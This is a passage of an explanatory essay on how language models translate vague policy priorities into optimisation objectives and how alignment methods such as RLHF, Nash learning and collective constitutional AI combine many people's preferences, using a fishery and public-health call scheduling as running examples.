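| Strict priority | Stock, with days at sea only as a tie-breaker | 10,000 t | 0 |
| Minimum stock | Days at sea, with at least 5,000 t of stock | 5,000 t | 1,000 |
| Weighted sum | 0.6 × stock/10,000 + 0.4 × days/1,000 | 2,000 t | 1,600 |

Strict priority closes the fishery, because any catch leaves fewer fish. The minimum-stock version is probably closest to what the official meant, but the 5,000-tonne minimum isn't in the instruction. The language model might have chosen that figure because it gives the largest catch. With Queensland's target of 60% of the unfished weight, the minimum would be 6,000 tonnes and the crews would lose 200 days.

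The weighted sum gives stocks the larger weight, but maximizing it still reduces them to the level at which the boats only break even. This happens because the language model divided days by 1,000, perhaps because that was last year's total. With that scaling, another 1,000 tonnes of stock adds 0.06 to the score, while the lost work subtracts 0.08. If the model had divided by 1,600, the most days the fishery can support, the lost work would subtract only 0.05 and the solver would close the fishery.

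All three versions would run without an error message. A well-designed tool would show the official all three plans and let them choose.

### Checking what the language model wrote

*OptArgus* describes software that looks for errors in optimisation problems that language models have written. One language model coordinates the check and passes the problem to specialists on the objective, the decision variables, the constraints and the code. The researchers compared it with a single checker that used the same language model and did everything in one step.

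| Test material | Measure | Single checker | OptArgus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 484 correct versions | Share with no false alarm | 48% | 85% |
| 1,266 versions with one planted error | Share where the top finding names the exact error | 34% | 40% |
| 6,292 real attempts by language models | Score for detecting any error (F1) | 0.52 | 0.62 |

F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and both missed errors and false alarms lower it, so even the better checker made many mistakes on real attempts. Those attempts came from 13 language models working on the same 484 problems. Human experts found errors in 15% of the best model's attempts and 87% of the worst model's. The researchers left out stronger models such as GPT-5.4 because the problems were too easy for them, though they note that such models can still fail on harder problems.

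A right answer didn't prove that a language model had written the problem correctly. For one model, 31% of the attempts that produced the right score contained an error. A language model might write "at most two" instead of "exactly two", for example, which makes no difference if the best plan uses two anyway. Another error on the researchers' list is letting the solver choose a quantity that should follow from earlier decisions. In a fishery, that could mean treating next year's stock as a free choice, regardless of this year's catch.

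Wrong weights are one of 83 error types on the list. In the paper's example, managers want cost to come before emissions, but the language model gives both a weight of 1, even though cost is measured in money and emissions in tonnes. Only 92 of the 6,292 attempts had any kind of error in the objective, compared with 1,126 for decision variables. The experts sorted real attempts only into broad categories, so nobody knows how many of the 92 involved weights.

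That low figure is weak evidence about public planning, because the researchers kept only problems worded clearly enough for experts to certify a correct version. "Protect jobs but put stocks first" would not have qualified. A checker can compare a formula with a clearly stated priority, but it can't determine what an official meant by a vague one.

### Who gets a phone call?

The most sustained research on vague priorities concerns ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends recorded health advice by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can call only a small share of them. In April 2022, a system called SAHELI began choosing whom to call. It uses machine learning to predict how each mother would respond, then ranks the mothers with a formula. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's reward is 1 for each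 mother who listens to a message for more than 30 seconds in a week, and 0 for anyone else. In a trial, SAHELI's calls reduced the fall in listening by 32% compared with making no calls. But the reward is no higher for mothers who are poorer or at higher risk.

In *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks*, Behari, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed letting the charity change such priorities by typing an instruction. A language model writes several reward functions, and reinforcement learning trains a calling policy on each one. The language model then receives data on which groups benefited, selects the best reward and revises it. The researchers tested 16 instructions in a simulation based on data from 7,668 mothers. On a scale where random calls score 0 and the researchers' own reward scores 1, the system averaged 0.93, against 0.57 for the charity's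 existing reward.

The weights behind the average differ widely. For an instruction to favour the oldest mothers, the researchers' reward counted one of them as much as 21 other mothers. In one example, the language model's reward counted her as much as about 1.7 others at first and 1.2 after revision. All three rewards favour older mothers, as instructed. Behari and colleagues also found that the system had trouble with an instruction about "technically challenged" mothers, meaning those who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. The language model's first version also included mothers who couldn't read and those who preferred evening calls.

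Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Act*, found that when instructions named two groups, Behari's system might strongly favour one, or choose a reward even though another was better for one group and no worse for the other. They therefore let the language model still write 20 candidate rewards but not choose among them. A separate program scores each reward for each group, and the user picks a rule for combining the scores, such as the highest total or the best score for the worst-off group.

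In simulations with real listening records and partly invented effects of calls, this roughly doubled the gain for the favoured groups, from 6.8% to 13.1%. It also helped with side effects. Favouring low-income mothers, for instance, could reduce the benefit to highly educated ones, whom the instruction didn't mention. The favoured groups' gain disappeared when the researchers told the language model to avoid such shifts. When they instead made avoiding them one of the separate program's scores, the gain rose to 15.4% and the shifts fell by about two-thirds. However, the rule balances the parts of one official's instruction, and the mothers had no say in it.

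Later researchers have tried to make the translation more reliable. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) and *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) further train language models to turn priorities into rewards. In *VORTEX*, Xiong and Tambe (2025) keep an organisation's existing reward and have the language model add a bonus for favoured groups, so users don't have to specify a weight.

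The size of that bonus is still a weight. In one example from the paper, an adjustment lowers the total benefit from 82.4 to 80.7 and raises coverage from 22% to 27.5%. The system then recommends a larger bonus for patients under 25. An official who accepts this advice gives up some total benefit for more coverage, perhaps without having considered how much of one to give up for the other. In their 2026 review of SAHELI, Verma and colleagues mention steering by language model only as follow-on research, not as part of the system that schedules real calls.

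### How do language models share things out?

When an instruction leaves a trade-off open, the language model's own tendencies may settle it. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models distribute tasks among 12 smaller ones of differing ability, and treated each task as a chance to work. Giving most tasks to the most capable recipients produced more for the cost but left the others with little work. The researchers scored equality from 0, where one recipient gets everything, to 1, where all get the same. The 20 models' allocations scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random allocation scored 0.82.

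Small changes in the prompt changed these results substantially. When the researchers limited DeepSeek-V3 to a one-sentence explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. An official could cause a similar shift just by asking for a shorter answer. When the researchers threatened Claude Sonnet 4 with penalties for inequality, its equality score rose from 0.49 to 0.72 and its efficiency fell by about a quarter.

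Shi and colleagues ranked the models by multiplying equality by efficiency, which is itself a value judgement. On that measure, a rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest and a rule that favoured the most productive recipients both beat all 20 models. This suggests that an authority with a clear principle should write it down as a rule. The recipients were programs, so the experiment can't show how a language model would treat families who fish for food.

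*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compared four language models with people who had answered the same questions about dividing goods fairly. People often chose the division that left everyone about equally satisfied, but the models rarely did. They more often proposed divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, which can still leave one person much happier than another. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to choose from a list of divisions, both consistently chose equality. A language model might therefore apply a different idea of fairness when an official asks it for a plan than when the official asks it to choose between plans.

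Companies have since replaced most of the models in these two studies, and newer ones may behave differently. Human answers are not a fixed standard either. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tests language models on medical allocation, cites studies of kidney allocation in which people's answers varied widely and were unstable. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) cites evidence that people often struggle to tell standards of fairness apart.

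### Simulated stakeholders

An analyst who can't get a deckhand to a workshop could ask a language model to answer as one. At the Howard River workshop, where nobody came from farming, a simulated farmer might have reminded the others what growers stood to lose. But its weights would have been a guess, and real farmers would have had no reason to accept a result based on them. Running the simulation 100 times wouldn't produce the views of 100 farmers, because every answer would come from the same model.

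Comparisons with real respondents suggest that the guesses can be worse for some groups than for others. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared two language models' answers with surveys from Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing about choices with uncertain outcomes. The models' answers were further from the real ones in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. The surveys weren't about planning, but a planner who switched languages to represent people better could also end up representing them less accurately, and would need their real answers to discover this.

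A more modest use is to predict the rest of a real person's answers. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) tested this with a choice experiment on home heating. The researchers gave language models details of each respondent's home, their environmental views and their first five choices, then asked the models to predict later choices. The benchmark was a conventional statistical model of choice. If accurate, such predictions could shorten a questionnaire, but someone would still have to recruit respondents and ask the first questions.

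### AI on the public's side

The public can use language models too. In Planetizen's *What the tsunami of votes against data centers can teach planners*, published in December 2026, Tom Sanchez argues that AI has made public comments easier to produce and much harder to trust. He contrasts comments with ballots, which count each registered voter once. In November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40.

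A ballot guards against invented people but collects little information about trade-offs. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. The result doesn't show how many would have accepted such a centre in return for lower taxes or a new school. Sanchez suspects the voters were frustrated because the usual planning process looked closed to them, and he doesn't think AI was the cause. In Palm Beach County, Florida, for example, a proposed data centre first appeared on an agenda meant for quick, uncontroversial items. Residents objected, and commissioners eventually rejected the proposal 5 to 1 after a meeting of more than 12 hours.

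Generated comments do most harm where officials count them. NESO says it weighs comments by relevance and evidence, which offers some protection against volume. But a language model can also write a convincing technical report. That ability could help residents who can't afford a consultant or spend an evening at a hearing. Sanchez cites a study of 115 California cities which found that speakers at public hearings were older than the average person and more likely to be white, male and homeowners.

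AI summaries could hide disagreements in the comments. A summary might group deckhands and boat owners under "industry concerns", even if the deckhands wanted more days at sea and the owners wanted more profit. NESO's promise that staff will read every original response is a good safeguard, but it will be harder to keep if language models increase the number of responses.

Brookings' *Could AI help communities navigate the data center boom?* (2026) asks whether AI could help the places that host data centres make better shared decisions. Residents might, for example, be able to question the planning model themselves. Someone living by the bay could type "keep the seagrass near the harbour without losing jobs" and see a plan in minutes, without persuading the authority to rerun its software. But two neighbours who typed the same sentence might get different plans because the language model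 set different exchange rates between seagrass and jobs. They could argue about those rates only if the tool displayed them, for example as jobs lost per square kilometre of seagrass.

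## What does this teach about aligning AI with many people's preferences?

The weight a language model gives to seagrass relative to jobs depends partly on its training, in which a company combines the judgements of many people. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which all the leading laboratories use, according to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The company uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

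A reward model therefore does the same job as the value function in a planning tool. The usual fitting method converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater picks one over the other, as in the choice experiments described earlier, and it gives each answer a single score for all raters. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a fisher and a birdwatcher disagree, this method treats their disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. That is reasonable when raters are checking arithmetic, but when they want different things, fitting a single score combines their priorities by a rule the company may never have chosen.

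### A vote that nobody called

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when the data used to fit a reward model leave out something that affects raters' choices, such as their income or job. They found that with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, and a model free to give each answer any score, the scores rank the answers by Borda count. This is an old voting rule that favours the option with the highest average support against each of the others.

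Suppose 100 raters compare three answers to the question "Should the bay close more seabed to trawling?"

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | A firm no | Both sides of the argument | A refusal to answer |
| 40 | Both sides of the argument | A refusal to answer | A firm no |

The firm no gets 60% of the votes against each alternative, so its average is 0.6. The answer with both sides gets 40% against the firm no and 100% against the refusal, an average of 0.7. The refusal averages 0.2. Fitting the standard formula gives the firm no a score of 1.24, the answer with both sides 1.55 and the refusal 0. Training therefore favours the answer with both sides, although 60% of the raters rank the firm no first.

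Many people would welcome that compromise. But if the refusal, which is nobody's favourite, were left out, the firm no would win by 60 to 40. The result depends on which answers the company happened to show people. Similarly, adding an extreme plan to the bay's list stretched the scale and changed the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that language models produce many near-copies of the same answer, and that the number of copies can also change the scores.

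Cleaning the data can also change the voting rule. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward. The scores then rank answers by how many majority contests they win, which is a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland. In the example, the firm no wins both its contests and comes first. An engineer who thought this step only removed noise would have switched the chatbot from a balanced answer to a one-sided one.

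Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college, with mostly high-income users who would rather not read about a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point each from seeing the information and 20% gain 10 points. Users gain 1.2 points on average from seeing it, but four out of five prefer the answer without it, so RLHF trains the chatbot to leave it out. Asking people to rate answers on a common scale could reveal the larger benefit, but it would also reward exaggeration.

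Raters can gain from false answers under the Borda count as well. If the 60 opponents of closure pretended to prefer the refusal to the answer that gives both sides, the firm no would win with an average of 0.6, against 0.5 for the refusal and 0.4 for the answer that gives both sides. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is a rule that follows one person drawn at random, like the lottery considered for the valley.

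### Overruling a unanimous choice

Real reward models have to score answers that no rater has seen, so they calculate scores from an answer's features instead of setting each answer's score independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features.

They tested two conditions. First, if every rater prefers one answer to another, the reward should rank the preferred answer higher. Second, if some set of weights can produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the method should return that ranking. They proved that the standard method and a broad family of related methods can fail both. This happens because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once. A change that improves the fit on many contested pairs may reverse a pair on which everyone agrees,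 if the two answers have very similar features.

Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that meets both conditions. It is based on majority votes between pairs of answers but never overrides unanimous agreement. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) turned this line of work into an algorithm that companies could run, and found that it produced fewer violations than the standard method on synthetic and real data. The algorithm still needs a faster approximation when there are many answers to rank.

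These proofs show that failures can happen, but not that they are common. Raters rarely all agree, and companies usually train the features along with the weights. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the unanimity failure to more flexible reward models, so a company can't assume that a larger model will avoid it.

### Choosing the rule deliberately

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers use the theory of voting and collective decisions to choose who gives feedback, in what form, and how to combine it. Developers can use the theory to see what each rule for combining feedback sacrifices, but not to determine which rule is right.

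Nash learning, an alternative to RLHF, looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) compared the two methods in *Distortion of AI Alignment* by dividing the highest possible average benefit by the average benefit each method achieves. They proved that no method has a better worst case than Nash learning when each person makes one comparison. When people's choices closely follow their preferences, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad.

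A method can do well on average and still serve one group badly. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that uses information about each user to give different groups different mixtures of answers, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best single mixture would have brought 28% more benefit than Nash learning did, but only 8% more than the new method did. Coffee is an easy test case because one person's cup doesn't affect anyone else's.

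In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a model should have to settle on one answer. They define pluralistic alignment in three ways that lead to different replies to the question about trawling.

| Form | What the model does | Reply about the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives the whole range of reasonable answers | Sets out the crews' case and the birdwatchers' case |
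| Steerable | Adopts a perspective when asked | Argues as a trawler owner would, if the user requests it |
| Distributional | Matches the spread of answers in a population | Opposes closure in 60% of replies if 60% of residents do |

Under each form, a developer still has to decide which answers count as reasonable, which perspectives a user may request, or which population to match. A more elaborate system doesn't necessarily help. *VITAL* (2025), a test on health questions, compared ordinary prompting with ModPlural, a system designed for pluralism. Prompting consistently covered more of the relevant values.

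### Principles written by the public

In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a language model compares answers using a written list of principles, and those comparisons are used to train a reward model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region, proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered offensive or irrelevant, which left 275.

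The researchers divided the participants into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, they multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice the size of the other. If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.74. If 99% of the larger group and 65% of the smaller group support it, it scores only 0.64, even though overall support is higher, at 88%. This method resembles Nash's product for bargaining and likewise protects the smaller group. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

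About half the concepts in the two lists overlapped, but the public's list put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The researchers then trained one model on each list, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and language. Raters judged the model trained on Anthropic's list slightly more harmless, by 22 points on a chess-style rating scale, or about 53 wins in 100 comparisons.

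"Collective Constitutional AI" (Huang et al., 2024) showed that a company could train a working model on principles from the public. But participants voted on each principle separately, so the exercise didn't measure how much of one they would give up for another. For example, someone could vote for a chatbot to be both honest and kind without saying what it should do when an honest answer would hurt someone. Huang and colleagues left the model to settle such conflicts.

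OpenAI has since tested a way to revise its published principles, the Model Spec. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to at least five prompts. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements centred on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Staff and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. After an internal review, the company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

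The 80% figure is weaker support for the Spec than it seems. The ranking model had already learned from human preference data, so it might have agreed with people even where the Spec was vague. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and participants judged answers without weighing one principle against another. They were not asked whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI lists these limits itself. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as changing in response to feedback and use, and includes collective alignment among the feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

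### Statements that a group can endorse

Language models can also help people look for agreement directly. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule designed so that near-identical statements don't split the vote. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves, criticise the winner and receive revised versions.

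The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK. In 75 groups of six, the researchers trained one randomly chosen member of each group as a mediator and offered a bonus for successful statements. The others preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers allowed for length. Outside judges found them clearer, but no better at including the minority's view. In other groups, people criticised a statement and then preferred the revised version to the original in about two-thirds of cases.

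Groups were less divided after using the machine, but not after members just read one another's opinions. Most participants came from an online recruitment platform, though Tessler and colleagues replicated the main findings with a representative sample. A later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), notes that the first statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, while the revised ones gave the minority extra weight. Giving the minority extra weight may be good, but the groups hadn't asked for it.

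Agreement on a statement can leave the difficult choice open. The crews and the birdwatchers might all endorse "protect the seabed while supporting local jobs", but plans A, B and C all fit that statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with the free exchange that deliberation is meant to be, and that Habermas himself didn't make consensus its goal. People also have to be willing to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) summarises a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run with AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study didn't show participants what such a system could write.

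### Should preferences be the target?

Some philosophers and computer scientists think that combining people's preferences is the wrong goal, however well it is done. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the assumption that alignment means matching preferences. They propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role, which the people concerned would negotiate. A good doctor, for example, follows the standards of medicine instead of taking a vote among patients. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, likewise argues that the task is to find principles that people widely consider fair despite their moral disagreements, through a process that gives nobody an arbitrary advantage.

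This view has an advantage when preferences are hostile or badly informed. If most raters enjoyed insults about a minority, a norm against abuse would protect the minority where a Borda count might not. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes a related position. It calls for a floor of non-negotiable objectives, which would act as a constraint in a planning tool and rule out many preferences people actually have.

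Halpern and colleagues object that if an AI follows written principles, somebody still has to combine people's opinions about which principles to adopt and use discretion when principles conflict. The public list of principles needed a cut-off, for instance, and a negotiation needs a rule for what happens if it fails. Principles can still help, because people who disagree about an answer may still agree on a fair procedure, and a written norm is easier to criticise than a score. But using principles instead of preferences doesn't remove the problem of combining people's views.

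### What carries over from planning

A planner can publish the trade-offs a plan implies by stating them in pounds per square kilometre. This is harder for a reward model, which has millions of numbers and no weight labelled "honesty", but researchers can still measure how it behaves. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a set of comparisons in which raters made half their choices on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They fitted a reward to each half and to both together, then tested the fitted rewards on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

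| Comparisons used | Harmful answer scored higher than the safe one | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mix of data acts much like a weight, so a company could publish the mix and a table like this one. Another version estimated a range of scores for each answer and lowered the scores of answers with a wide range. It preferred the harmful answer in only 13.4% of cases, with an accuracy of 66.2%. However, testing answers alone may not be enough, and a table of trade-offs for one task may not hold for another. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that in one type of organisational decision, models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how closely their reasoning followed the organisation's values.

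Like NESO, a chatbot can describe options and leave the choice to somebody else. When someone asks about trawling, for example, it can set out the plans and what each group would lose. It can't leave the choice open when it has to act, such as when a user asks for help with something dangerous and it must either help or refuse. Even when it only describes options, someone has to decide what to include, just as OpenAI selected the answers that its participants ranked.

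Recording who was asked has the strongest technical support of these lessons. Standard training pools the comparisons without names, so the reward can't distinguish a poor pupil's strong need from a rich pupil's mild annoyance. Brodkey and colleagues' method works only if the developer knows which groups a person belongs to, both in training and in use. Keeping each person's answers together also helps. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that doesn't care from one split evenly between strong opposing views, while two per person can be enough under certain conditions. But the records would be sensitive, and somebody has to define the groups. In the public-principles exercise, splitting one group into two identical ones would have multiplied its share of agreement into the score twice, lowering every score short of full agreement. The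 researchers also couldn't balance the sample by race because of the survey company's records.

The American system for allocating kidneys is part of the case for letting people change the objectives, and not only the weights. In the early 2000s, it considered time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would add. Patients and others objected that it might be unfair to older people and neglect urgent cases. After public consultation, a new formula weighed ten factors, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, and doctors and patient groups widely praised it. The process took 20 years. The public-principles exercise was much faster and let people write their own statements, but the researchers removed some that they thought training on principles couldn't achieve, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". The Bochum stakeholders met the same obstacle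 with technical reliability. A developer could at least publish the objectives it rejects and its reasons.

AI labs already revise their rules, as OpenAI does with its Spec, but their appeal processes are less developed. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise, the company's own reviewers made the final decisions, and participants could not contest how staff had interpreted their views. Boston's parents could at least appeal to a superintendent who had the power to withdraw the school timetable. An independent panel could have similar power over a chatbot, but only if the company agreed to follow its rulings or a law required it to. Revision can also undo a good rule, as happened to the American income weights.

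### Where the comparison fails

A planning body has a legal mandate, a defined population and a named decision-maker. People who dislike the pathway chosen for Britain's energy plan will know whom to blame and can vote against the government. A company that develops a general-purpose model decides how the model behaves, but no electorate gave it that job, and users at home or abroad can't vote out its managers.

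The missing boundary makes it hard to say whose preferences count. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone a system will affect, which for a general-purpose model includes people who never use it. Neither a sample of American adults nor one of people in 19 countries who read English represents that population, though either may be a sensible place to begin. Even a perfect rule for combining preferences wouldn't correct for the people left out. A company that deploys a model for one hospital or one fishery is much closer to the planner's position, because it can identify the people affected and the official in charge.

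The tasks also differ because the bay's authority compares a few plans whose effects experts have estimated, while a reward model has to extend a small set of judgements to new prompts, new answers and new people. Two groups might agree on every answer they saw and still find that the model behaves differently on a question neither considered. Planners can reopen a decision about one reserve, but changing a reward may affect thousands of unrelated answers.

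A language model has an easier task than the authority in one respect, because it can give different users different answers. If half its users want one kind of answer and half want another, any single mixture satisfies users half the time on average, but a model given each user's preference can satisfy everyone. The authority can't close a square of seabed for the birdwatchers and leave it open for the crews. Personalized answers therefore work well for tone or taste. They work less well for public questions, because they can narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already think, as Halpern and colleagues warn. If the crews' chatbots emphasize lost jobs and the birdwatchers' chatbots emphasize lost seagrass, both groups may be happy with their chatbots but will still have to agree on one map of the bay.
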